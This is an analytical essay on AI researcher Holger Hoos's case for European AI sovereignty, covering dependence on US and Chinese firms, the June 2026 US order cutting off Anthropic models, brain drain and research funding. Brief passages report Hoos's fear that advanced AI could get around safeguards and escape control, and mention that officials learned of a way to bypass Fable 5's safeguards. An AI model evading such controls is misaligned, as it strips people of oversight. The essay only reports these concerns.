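# Holger Hoos on European AI sovereignty and dependence on US and Chinese technology companies

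## Who Holger Hoos is and which AI risks he takes most seriously

Holger Hoos is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and a regular participant in the European debate about technological sovereignty. Since 2018 he has argued that Europe is losing control of its economy, culture and politics by relying on AI from a few foreign companies. The companies he names are usually American. He blames this dependence on researchers leaving Europe and on public investment that is too small and too scattered.

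Hoos came to that debate from the technical side, as one of the originators of automated machine learning (AutoML). Machine learning programs improve by finding patterns in data, and AutoML uses software to make many of the choices that specialists otherwise make when they set up such a program. Hoos told Georg Scholl in *We need a CERN for AI in Europe* that he spent 20 years of his scientific career in Canada. In January 2022 he began building a new research group at Aachen with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German award that carries 5 million euros, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package for interview inquiries with Prof. Holger H. Hoos*. He also holds a chair at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

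In 2018 he co-founded CLAIRE (since renamed CAIRNE), a confederation of European AI research laboratories, and he chairs its board. CAIRNE's *A European Vision for AI* lists less dependence on non-European technology among its aims. Hoos therefore speaks for laboratories that would gain from the public money he asks for. He told Scholl that Europe needs a network of AI computers, and that some of his own group's work needs computing capacity it could never afford alone. This interest is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people who have no laboratory to fund, though it does not make him wrong.

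### The terms of the debate

Technological sovereignty here means the ability of a state or region to develop, run and govern a key technology without the consent of foreign firms or governments. A sovereign region may still buy from abroad, but it could carry on if the seller refused.

In AI, the argument centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, a US company, made one of the frontier models of early 2023, GPT-4. Developers train a model by adjusting a vast number of internal values, called weights, until it performs well on huge amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes enormous processing capacity, and so does running it for millions of users. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable machines can then run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot easily withdraw them.

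Hoos thinks publishing a model is not enough. At a press briefing in December 2023, recorded in full in Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), he said that even when a model is freely available, outsiders do not know exactly how it works, what data went into it or how it will behave when it matters. He wanted the whole process of creating the model to be open.

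### What he fears now and what he fears later

Hoos spoke about the future of European AI at AICon, a conference of the research centre hessian.AI, in July 2023 (date from RWTH Aachen University, *Recording of Talk by Holger Hoos at Hessian AICon 2023*, 2024). In his abstract, he wrote that "the real risks we are currently facing" lay in technological dependency and the problematic use of fairly weak AI, not in superintelligence (machines that far surpass people) or value alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values). He wrote that language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from text to produce text, would transform AI and its uses but were far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of human intelligence.

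Hoos is concerned about AGI, although the abstract alone would suggest otherwise. At the December 2023 briefing, he called for a ban on research that aims to create it, because he thinks society is nowhere near ready to handle AGI responsibly, regardless of how far off it is. Asked how a ban could work, he pointed to human cloning. He said that nobody in Germany would fund such work, no public institution would employ someone to do it, and a biotechnology company probably wouldn't either.

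Hoos asked how many people would still work in Elon Musk's factories if Musk had a robot that could do every job there. With such automation, he expected inequality, already extreme in many places, to grow, and people who draw much of their purpose from work to lose that purpose. He was also concerned about control of AI. He saw no technical reason why progress should stop once machines matched people, and if it continued he would worry greatly, because an intelligent system can get around many safeguards. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, saying it makes no sense to start taking it seriously only after astronomers have found the asteroid that will hit in three years.

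Kristian Kersting, a machine learning professor at TU Darmstadt who sat on the same panel, responded to Hoos's comparison by saying that nobody debates asteroids as if they mattered as much as climate change. He feared that talk of AGI was becoming a smokescreen for present problems. Hoos agreed about priorities. He said the damage people could do with existing AI was far more urgent, and he cited the elections of 2024, in which by one count two billion people would vote and in which generative AI could for the first time be used to manipulate politics on a large scale. He still wanted some researchers to work on AGI risk, much as NASA has people who work on asteroids, but he did not want the subject to dominate public debate.

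So the ranking in the abstract is by urgency, and "currently" is an important qualifier in his sentence. If the risks were ranked by severity, AGI would be at or near the top.

Dependence ranks high among Hoos's concerns partly because it is connected to his other worries. On alignment, he asked whose values a company would build into its AI. He saw no sign that OpenAI was drawing on a broad and diverse range of values, and he doubted that one could really demand this of a technology firm. He thought the choice needed a wider debate in society. On safety, he objected that a few global companies increasingly do leading research behind closed doors, where legitimate public questions go unanswered. He called that development extremely dangerous, and not only with regard to AGI. Both objections concern who makes the decisions and who can examine the work, as does his objection to dependence.

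### Why he signed the pause letter

Hoos signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, that called for a six-month moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. His signature seems odd because a few months later he told an audience that superintelligence was not the real present risk.

In an interview that year, the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos gave modest reasons for the pause. He said it should serve to find out where current systems were weak and what regulation could reduce the risks. More time would be better, he said, but holding back development for much longer was unrealistic. In his view, the important result was that the letter had started a public debate about whether people want to let such technology "run wild". These reasons assume only that companies were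 releasing systems faster than anyone understood them, not that AGI is close.

Asked what should happen instead of a long halt, Hoos first said that Microsoft and Google were leading the field more or less alone, and that it was not good for a few profit-driven US corporations to control key technologies. He wanted public investment modelled on the effort to sequence the human genome, including a large European research centre.

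The letter had an obvious weakness as a way to slow AI development, because the pause was voluntary. Kersting pointed to this in December 2023, noting that Musk had wanted a six-month pause and after six months had his own AI system. Hoos's narrower aim, a public argument about regulation, did not depend on the companies stopping.

### The bubble warning of 2025

In an interview that RWTH Aachen University dates to 2 September 2025 and lists as "Holger Hoos on the AI crash", Hoos warned of a possible AI bubble in the United States. In *Disillusionment in the US*, JARA, a research alliance to which he belongs, summarises his warning that language models and projects such as autonomous driving were failing to meet expectations, and that the disappointment could hurt stock markets and public trust. He saw an opportunity for Europe in assistive systems, which help people with their work rather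 than replace them.

Hoos calls his approach human-centred AI. In 2023 he described it as AI that helps people recognise and make up for their weaknesses and leaves them the areas in which they are strong. He regarded trying to make ChatGPT behave ever more like a human as a kind of dead end, and urged Europe to build smaller systems that learn from less but better data. His favourite example is DeepL, a translation company that, by his account, roughly caught up with Google despite starting with far less data.

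Many others were also worried about a bubble. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta assumed there was one and expected to emerge a winner, according to heise online's *Warnings of the AI bubble bursting are increasing*, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no resemblance to the dot-com boom that collapsed in 2000. The crash had not come by late November 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled within a year to $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported that month in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. But the financial half of the warning could still come true. The Bank of England said share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

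The technical half, that language models were falling short, has fared much worse.

### His view of AI's limits against the record of 2026

Hoos gave his fullest account of those limits in August 2025, a week after OpenAI presented its GPT-5 model, at a briefing recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). He said that all existing AI was very far from AGI. He gave logical reasoning as his first example and rated GPT-5 very poor at it compared with people. Language models work statistically, but showing that a program is correct requires applying rules of inference, and he said that models had serious trouble writing correct, secure and efficient code. Another kind of AI, built for rigorous reasoning, already far outperformed human teams at such tasks, he said, and chipmakers depended on it to check that their hardware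 works. He saw no way for scaling or incremental improvement ever to give language models these abilities.

Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, accepted the weaknesses but rejected the conclusion. He argued that anyone who extended the trend of the previous few years had to expect machine-written code to become clearly better than human code at some point. Larger models had already acquired skills that nobody foresaw, such as learning from a handful of examples. Hoos still did not expect language models to come anywhere near what specialised reasoning systems could already do, even if the trend continued.

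Events over the next fifteen months supported Hagendorff's view. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The same day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The question of whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs are strong examples of the rigorous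 reasoning that Hoos could see no path to, and they come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

Part of Hoos's position still holds. Lean belongs to the rule-based side of computing that he was defending, and it can guarantee that a proof is correct, which fluent mathematical prose cannot. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day over a sign error. In 2023 Hoos remarked that nobody had yet sensibly combined logical reasoning systems with large language models, and models that write proofs for Lean are one way of doing so. His definition of AGI also includes emotional intelligence, which proving theorems does not demonstrate. But logical reasoning was the example he led with, and without it he needs a new argument for his "very far" claim.

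The pace of research is relevant to his longer-term fear. In 2025 Hagendorff called AI agents that build cleverer agents speculative and barely observable. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

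Forecasters disagree about the timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Hoos's asteroid argument holds on either date. He said that society should prepare long before the asteroid is in view, and fourteen years is not long to prepare for something he expects to upend work and perhaps escape control. If the 2027 forecast is right, his ranking of risks by urgency is out of date by his own standard.

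It is not known whether he would now agree. His known statements on the limits of AI date from 2025 and earlier, before any of these results, and no 2026 statement revising them has come to light. His public statements since then have been about sovereignty. He gave a keynote on the subject in December 2025 at a conference of HPI, a German computing institute, and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a viewpoint he wrote with Morten Irgens, CAIRNE's deputy chair. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos write that Europe "cannot afford to remain dependent on AI developed elsewhere".

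That worry grows as the models improve, because a foreign supplier's refusal to provide access does far more harm when the AI does the work of engineers and scientists than when it is a clumsy chatbot. Experts consulted by the EU's AI Office expect frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026), a press release from the European AI Forum, an advocacy group, describes this as Europe facing the consequences of years of hesitation.

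Hoos saw an opening for Europe if large language models turned out to be a dead end, because a region without any could specialise in smaller assistive systems while the Americans pursued a failing approach. The results of 2026 make that a much riskier bet. They strengthen his case for worrying about dependence, but weaken his case for thinking that Europe can escape it cheaply.

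## The case that relying on foreign AI companies costs Europe its sovereignty

Hoos has made his argument about dependence most fully with Morten Irgens, in two opinion articles for Science Business, a news outlet on research policy. Hoos and Irgens published the first in October 2023. The second, from early 2026, criticises the European Commission for claiming to have created a "CERN for AI", a research centre on the model of the particle physics laboratory CERN. Together with Hoos's 2023 interview with the Humboldt Foundation, the articles give an argument in four steps:

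1. **AI enters every sector and public service.** In 2023 Hoos and Irgens expected AI to affect "all aspects of our lives" because it would help to advance every field of science and technology. By 2026 Hoos and Irgens were calling it vital infrastructure in the making.
2. **A few foreign companies control the best systems.** In the Humboldt Foundation interview, Hoos named Microsoft and Google. He and Irgens put American success down to scale, meaning large teams of experts, vast computing resources and enormous amounts of data.
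3. **Everyone else has to buy from those companies, on the companies' terms.** Without public investment, Hoos said in the same interview, small and medium-sized firms are "forced to buy the technology" from US giants.
4. **Europe therefore loses control of its own affairs.** Dependence undermines European sovereignty "economically, culturally and geopolitically", Hoos and Irgens wrote.

The conclusion is the boldest claim in the argument and has the least support in the texts. A region does not usually lose sovereignty by buying from abroad, as Europe does with nearly all its coffee. AI would be different if the supplier or its government could refuse to deliver or change the terms, and if the buyer had no good substitute. Neither article states that premise. Hoos speaks of firms being forced to buy, and leaves the reader to infer that the seller then sets the terms.

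Hoos and Irgens also give no examples of the economic, cultural and geopolitical losses they list. The interview illustrates the economic loss a little by discussing small firms. Hoos's question from December 2023 about whose values a company builds into its models relates to the cultural loss. There was no example of the geopolitical loss until the US government provided one in June 2026.

### From "deeply dependent" to "technological vassal"

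In October 2023 Hoos and Irgens wrote that Europe was "quickly becoming deeply dependent" on AI from a handful of foreign firms. In early 2026 they described that dependence as complete and specified US firms, writing that Europe "has become a technological vassal of a few major US technology companies". They now spoke of restoring Europe's sovereignty, as if it had already been lost.

The metaphor also implies more than dependence, because a vassal owes service to a lord. The two authors name nothing that Europe owes to American companies, so "vassal" is better read as emphasis than as description. Donald Trump's return to the White House between the two articles may explain the sharper tone, though neither author mentions it.

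Hoos repeatedly discussed the subject in German media during those years. RWTH Aachen's *Informationspaket für Interviewanfragen mit Professor Holger H. Hoos* includes interviews with Südwest Presse in July 2024 on the need for a European AI solution, Deutschlandfunk in January 2025 on the importance of European AI, and heise in June 2025 on trustworthy AI from Europe. In July 2025 he discussed Trump's AI action plan with Handelsblatt.

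The best long-run figures show that Europe's dependence on foreign digital technology rose only slowly, by about half a percentage point between 2010 and 2023, according to idw's *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit steigt* (2026). Over the same period the United States cut its dependence by six points and China by almost eleven. European countries relied almost completely on foreign providers for digital platforms. The figures come from a University of Bonn comparison of 51 countries, 16 of them European, that covers trade in digital goods and services, use of digital platforms, and patents.

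Europe was already dependent and stayed so while its rivals became less dependent. That fits the two authors' complaint about a widening gap much better than the phrase "quickly becoming". But the index covers digital technology in general and ends just as ChatGPT was taking off, so it offers little evidence about AI models.

In AI, American and Chinese suppliers differ most clearly in compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). These are shares of world capacity, not of European purchases. But most companies rent compute as a cloud service, and for a European company that wants a lot of it, far more is under American control than European or Chinese. American and Chinese models have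 also dominated the market so far, according to *German AI model Soofi S*.

### Concentration is a separate complaint

Hoos mixes two objections to the AI companies Europe relies on: that they are foreign, and that they are few and answer to shareholders. He raised both when he complained to the Humboldt Foundation about profit-driven US corporations, adding that the field is too important to leave to industry alone.

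Hoos says "US-based" each time, so he has not himself claimed that European giants would be just as bad, but his reasons suggest it. A small manufacturer in Aachen that has to take whatever a dominant supplier offers is no better off if the supplier is based in Munich. He also wants a public remedy, and a European Microsoft would not meet his conditions. In 2023 he and Irgens asked for a centre "publicly funded and responsible to the public", and in 2026 they praised CERN for taking only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests.

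Hoos evidently does not object to a European champion as such, however. His favourite precedent for catching up is Airbus, a very large company with only one comparable rival. He told the Humboldt Foundation that most experts had given Airbus no chance against Boeing, and that it succeeded because Europe invested in the vision.

The two complaints are separate, because more competition can ease one without easing the other. In 2023 Hoos named two leaders, Microsoft (through its partnership with OpenAI) and Google. By June 2026 the models that most worried Washington came from OpenAI and from Anthropic, a company he had not mentioned. A third strong competitor helps a small firm looking for a better price, but it does not make Europe more sovereign, since all three are American.

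### American firms and Chinese firms

China has almost dropped out of Hoos's argument over the years. In June 2018, when he was promoting the new confederation CLAIRE, his concern was standards of conduct, and it applied equally to Chinese and US suppliers. He told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Europeans wanted to use AI on a very large scale, but questioned whether they should if the technology came only from China or the US. According to Leiden University's *Europe loses AI battle*, he was not convinced that such technology would come with the focus on responsible use that Europeans consider necessary.

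Hoos and Irgens mention China once in their October 2023 piece, when they write that Europe's gap with both the US and China has grown. Their explanation of how the leaders got ahead then discusses only American companies. When the Humboldt Foundation asked Hoos whether Europe could still catch up with the US and China, he answered with two American examples, Boeing and ChatGPT. The 2026 article does not mention China.

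This emphasis reasonably reflects where Europe's dependence lies now. But a European company that wants to leave its American suppliers may well turn to a Chinese model, and Hoos does not say in these texts whether that would be an improvement.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered a civil servant in Paris as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration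 and considered the software flaws the model found to be minor and already known.

Americans therefore lost access along with everyone else. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days before. Few businesses can have built much on it, so the damage to most users was probably slight.

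Mythos mattered more to governments. Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. After weeks of negotiations, the company offered the EU access in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also shut out ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Many allied governments already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

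On 26 June Washington let a list of "trusted partners", all of them American, use Mythos 5 again, Chatham House noted. Foreign employees of the listed organisations could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A French engineer at a listed company could thus use a model that the French state could not. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But only some US organisations had Mythos 5 back by then, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

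In the meantime, Europeans could continue ordinary work with lower-quality models. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration had shown Fable 5 doing. But the obvious substitutes were also American, so a European customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI was still exposed to decisions in Washington. Later in June, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House.

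The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal basis "novel and uncertain". Fable 5's users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code, and US regulators had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department also used a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, to exclude foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit followed on 23 June. None of this helped anyone in Europe on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it.

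The episode supports the geopolitical step in Hoos's argument. A close ally lost access to a leading technology without warning and, as The Next Web observed, had to negotiate with the US government, not the company, to get it back. It also suggests that Hoos and Irgens, who write about control by companies, have focused on the wrong party, because here the company wanted to sell and its government stopped it. In September 2026, a group of European economists, politicians and AI experts described the danger more accurately when they warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, as reported in trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

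The case gives less support to the word "vassal". Washington gave national security as its reason, and there is no sign that it was trying to extract concessions from Europe. The cut-off of Fable 5 also lasted less than three weeks, so nobody yet knows what a long one would do. That depends heavily on the first step of the argument, because an order against a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for two years would be far more serious than one against a model that had been public for a few days.

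After the Anthropic shutdown, politicians from an unusually wide political range called for AI sovereignty, as Hoos would have wanted. They included Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. France's advisory council on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, saw the shutdown as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal (*Dependence Day?*, 2026). There was less agreement about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

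### Managed interdependence

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tanks Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels, argues that full sovereignty is out of reach for almost any country. AI depends on a long chain of inputs, from minerals and energy through chips and networks to data, models and skilled people, and different countries control the choke points. A government that tries to own the whole chain may spend a lot of public money on systems that perform worse than those it could have bought and that few people use.

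They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would work out whom it depends on for each link in the chain. It would then decide where it can feasibly intervene, spread its purchases across several suppliers and allies, and use technical standards and procurement rules to make switching easy.

This proposal is compatible with most of what Hoos says. One can accept that AI is spreading everywhere and that a few foreign companies lead, and still deny that Europe must therefore lose its self-determination. That would depend on how well Europe manages its relationship with those companies.

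Tanner and colleagues also offer some direct evidence against the picture of Europe as a vassal. They place the EU in the same top group as the United States and China, with member states among the leaders in every layer except computing hardware. This rating is limited evidence, because a country can be among the leaders in a layer and still be far behind the first. Hardware is also a large exception, since every model has to run on it, and the EU's 5% share of the world's AI compute fits poorly with a place in the top group. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also fund both think tanks. The think tanks state that donations did not influence the findings, and there is no reason to assume otherwise, but this funding calls for the same caution as Hoos's interest in laboratory funding.

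Hoos's texts offer a partial reply. He has not asked for self-sufficiency. He told the Humboldt Foundation that the European centre should be open to the whole world, and CERN, his model, exists because twelve countries saw that none could compete alone. But when he and Irgens write that Europe must not remain dependent on AI from elsewhere, they do not say how much dependence would be tolerable, or in which parts of the chain. The think tanks' method of examining each part separately is a better way to answer that question.

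The events of June matter here because spreading purchases across three American companies protects well against a price rise or a bankruptcy but very poorly against action by the US government. Managed interdependence therefore requires at least one capable supplier outside the United States. That supplier could be European, as Hoos wants, or Chinese.

### Open-weight models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. Neither the developer nor its government can easily take back a model that users have downloaded, which weakens the claim that users must accept the supplier's terms. Some countries already prefer these models to American ones, according to Chatham House.

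The Economist has called Chinese AI "insurance" against an American lockout. *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, by the German think tank cep, accepts the point but objects that an escalation over Taiwan would create similar risks. That seems overstated for models already in use. A conflict could stop new versions from arriving, but the copies on European machines would keep working. At the present pace of progress, though, they would soon be outdated, so the protection would be temporary.

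cep's second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that political control in China affects the training data, because censorship shapes the Chinese-language internet from which models learn. It cites a study in Nature which found that models followed the party line on China-related topics in Chinese and were more critical in English. Europeans rarely write prompts in Chinese, so they would presumably encounter less of this than Chinese users do, but they would still be relying on a model trained on data shaped by Chinese censorship.

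Hoos's objection that publishing a model still leaves its training data unknown applies to Chinese models as much as to any others. Open weights reduce a supplier's geopolitical leverage and spare small firms from having to buy access from a large one, but they barely address his cultural worry. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok took a similar view in an interview with Dümler and Lüber (2025), in *AI made in Europe*. She considered models that run locally an enormous opportunity for universities, and cheaper and easier to adapt to European languages, but she still thought Europe had to develop its own.

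Some Europeans are doing so. Kutyniok said that the French company Mistral offers one of the best models for running on a user's own computer, and that many of its users are American. In mid-June 2026, within days of the cut-off, a German research consortium announced Soofi S, a non-commercial open-source model optimised for German. The consortium trained it on 27 trillion tokens (fragments of text and code), using up to 1,024 graphics processors at once, and it did better than similar models on German-language tasks, according to *German AI model Soofi S*. Europeans therefore do not have to buy from large American companies for every purpose. But those similar models are much less capable than Fable 5, and Hoos's third step still describes Europeans' position fairly well for work that needs the most capable system available.

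## Loss of researchers and underfunding of public AI research

Hoos begins his account of Europe's dependence with the loss of researchers. From 2018 onwards he warned of a "brain drain", a term that covers both researchers leaving universities for companies and researchers leaving Europe for other regions, chiefly the United States. A researcher who leaves a university post in Leiden for Google in California does both, but one who joins a Google laboratory in Amsterdam stays in Europe, and a professor who moves to Stanford stays in academia. Most of the recent data cover moves between countries, while Hoos's fullest arguments concern moves to industry.

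### From universities to companies

When Hoos raised the alarm on NOS in June 2018, Leiden University summarised the problem as a "negative spiral". More and more students wanted to study computer science and applied mathematics. AI experts had to teach them, which left less time for research, so some universities limited admissions. This reduced the number of specialists who could later teach and do research, although demand for them was growing very fast. Higher salaries and better facilities in the US and China drew away many of the remaining specialists.

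Two months later the newspaper NRC asked four Dutch universities about the problem. The University of Amsterdam had already capped its AI places for lack of teachers, according to Computable (2018). Companies including Bosch, Volkswagen, Google and Facebook were offering researchers more than €100,000 a year, so some of the people universities lost went to European firms. Google told NRC that it funded more than 250 academic projects a year. Nobody kept central records of where departing researchers went, and the universities could not say how large the loss was.

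About 90% of Dutch AI graduates were finding work outside academia, according to DutchNews' *AI braindrain threatens ‘new generation of scientists’* (2018). Most graduates in technical subjects never plan to become academics, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. It would be a problem if the remaining 10% were too few to teach the next students.

The best early evidence is a study of AI research that the publisher Elsevier released in December 2018. Over the previous five years, the largest net flow of researchers was from universities outside the US to American industry. Europe had a net loss of academics to companies at home and abroad. Hoos told Times Higher Education that the drain from universities was "progressing at an alarming rate" (*Warning over brain drain of European AI talent to industry*, 2018). Elsevier's study gives much less reason for alarm about academics leaving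 Europe, because over 20 years the share who left for more than two years was only one percentage point higher than the share who arrived.

In May 2019, Hoos said in Times Higher Education's *Europe ‘losing ground’ to US and China on AI research* (2019) that Europe was "losing ground every week". He now also stressed a safety risk. If demand for AI outgrew the supply of experts, he expected that employers would give the work to people who did not understand the systems they were building, and that "some pretty bad things" would follow.

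In 2022, Hoos told Scholl that companies attract researchers with large amounts of good data, large computing capacity and better pay. He said that people who join Google or DeepMind also find far more strong colleagues in their own field than any university group can offer. His own problem in Aachen was recruiting talented people, he said, not a shortage of money.

Few professors could say that, but Hoos had just received his Humboldt Professorship. The remark still complicates his case for more funding. If trained people are scarce, some of the extra grant money will only help laboratories outbid each other for them. The money does more good when it pays for training places, or for computers and salaries that might keep people in universities.

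Hoos did not begrudge his former students their jobs in industry, and he was glad that companies did cutting-edge research. But he objected to their doing most of it, because companies focus especially on short-term results, while universities can look further ahead and give more weight to what society needs. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 do not fit this description of companies well, since there was no commercial demand for a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Still, a company can drop such work at any time without the public having a say.

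### From Europe to other regions

*Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, used LinkedIn profiles to track AI workers, defined as people who listed at least two AI skills or held an AI job. It found that European countries were losing significant talent to the United States. But of the six countries whose moves it tracked in the first five months of 2024, only France had more departures than arrivals. Germany lost many AI workers to the US but still had more arrivals than departures, with much of its gain coming from India.

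Interface also cited an estimate, originally from the venture capital firm Sequoia, that Europe has 30% more AI experts per head than the US and nearly three times as many as China. Hoos and Irgens themselves wrote in 2023 that Europe fell behind despite its excellent researchers. If Europe has so many experts, the loss of researchers cannot be the main reason it has so few leading AI companies.

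Europe may be losing the AI staff it most needs. In January 2026, Kiorri reported in *The AI brain drain* that Europe had a substantial net outflow of senior AI staff, and that American salaries for comparable AI jobs were 30% to 70% higher than in most of Europe. Kiorri also cited figures from the investment firm Atomico showing that Europe's net gain of tech workers halved from about 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024. Those figures cover all tech workers, not only AI staff, and still show a net gain in 2024. Among scientists, the difference in quality between those leaving and those arriving looks small. According to the Rathenau Institute's *International mobility of AI scientists*, those who leave the Netherlands are cited only slightly more than those who arrive, and the pattern is the same in most of the countries it compared.

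Siddhi Pal, a researcher at Interface, argued in *The EU's AI moment can stop tech talent brain drain* (February 2025) that the flow of talent had shifted in Europe's favour. Pal expected Donald Trump's opposition to immigration and diversity programmes to push people towards Europe. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which Pal co-wrote for Interface, found that more AI workers were moving from the US to Europe than the other way. It covers 1.6 million people whose public profiles the company Revelio Labs had collected by September 2025, and it separates researchers and engineers who work on deep learning from ordinary software developers and people who only know about AI.

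Revelio Labs (2026) found the same reversal among tech workers in general, while moves in both directions had declined. Science Business reported that Europe's gain is very small and comes from a steep fall in moves to the US. The data end too early to reflect the $100,000 fee for skilled workers' visas that the US announced in September 2025.

Interface's figures for single countries show much larger changes, but they are hard to believe. In about a year, the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65% in Germany and 87% in the Netherlands, and fell by 45% in France. A loss that large would surely have attracted attention in France. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model that got 80% right in a test on 100 of them, so some of these people may have changed category without changing country. The share of German AI workers with a German first degree rose from 46% to 49.8%,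 a change of more believable size.

Other measures point in different directions:

- The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and by 80% in the last year alone.
- American gains of highly skilled workers of all kinds have continued to grow despite stricter immigration policy, according to BCG (2026).
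- The share of new US PhD graduates, in all subjects, who take their first job in Europe keeps falling, according to Learning News' *US PhD graduates turn away from Europe despite rising demand*.
- Germany had a small net outflow of leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, according to the AI Index figures in ETV Bharat (2026).

The last of these comes closest to covering the people Hoos means. It puts 48,500 such authors and inventors in Germany and 220,520 in the United States, or roughly 580 and 650 per million inhabitants. Germany is therefore not short of them, but on this measure it was still losing slightly more of them than it gained.

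So the United States has become less attractive to AI talent since Hoos first spoke, and his picture of talent streaming out of Europe is now out of date. None of these newer datasets tests his complaint about universities, so that complaint is not outdated. A professor who leaves a Dutch university for an American company's office in Amsterdam still counts as part of Europe's AI workforce. According to Interface, that workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, whereas the negative spiral implied a shrinking supply, but universities could still have lost researchers while the total grew.

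### Too little money, too thinly spread

In 2020 the European Commission supported its call for more investment with figures for 2016. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020), Europe invested €3.2 billion in AI research and innovation that year, while Asia invested €6.5 billion, about twice as much, and North America €12.1 billion, almost four times as much. Innovation Origins' *Why Europe should have its own AI centre* (2018) gives the same figure for Europe but €9.7 billion for Asia and €18.6 billion for North America, about three times and almost six times as much. The two sets of figures look like the lower and upper ends of one estimate. Europe is far behind in both, but neither set separates public research funding from company spending.

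The same problem affects the goal Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set in February 2020, to attract €20 billion a year in AI investment over the next decade. That was more than six times the 2016 figure, and it included money from industry and the member states. The EU itself planned in 2018 to spend much less, €1.5 billion over three years, or €500 million a year. Hoos and Irgens wrote in 2023 that von der Leyen had not delivered on this vision, but they gave no figure for what the EU had attracted by then.

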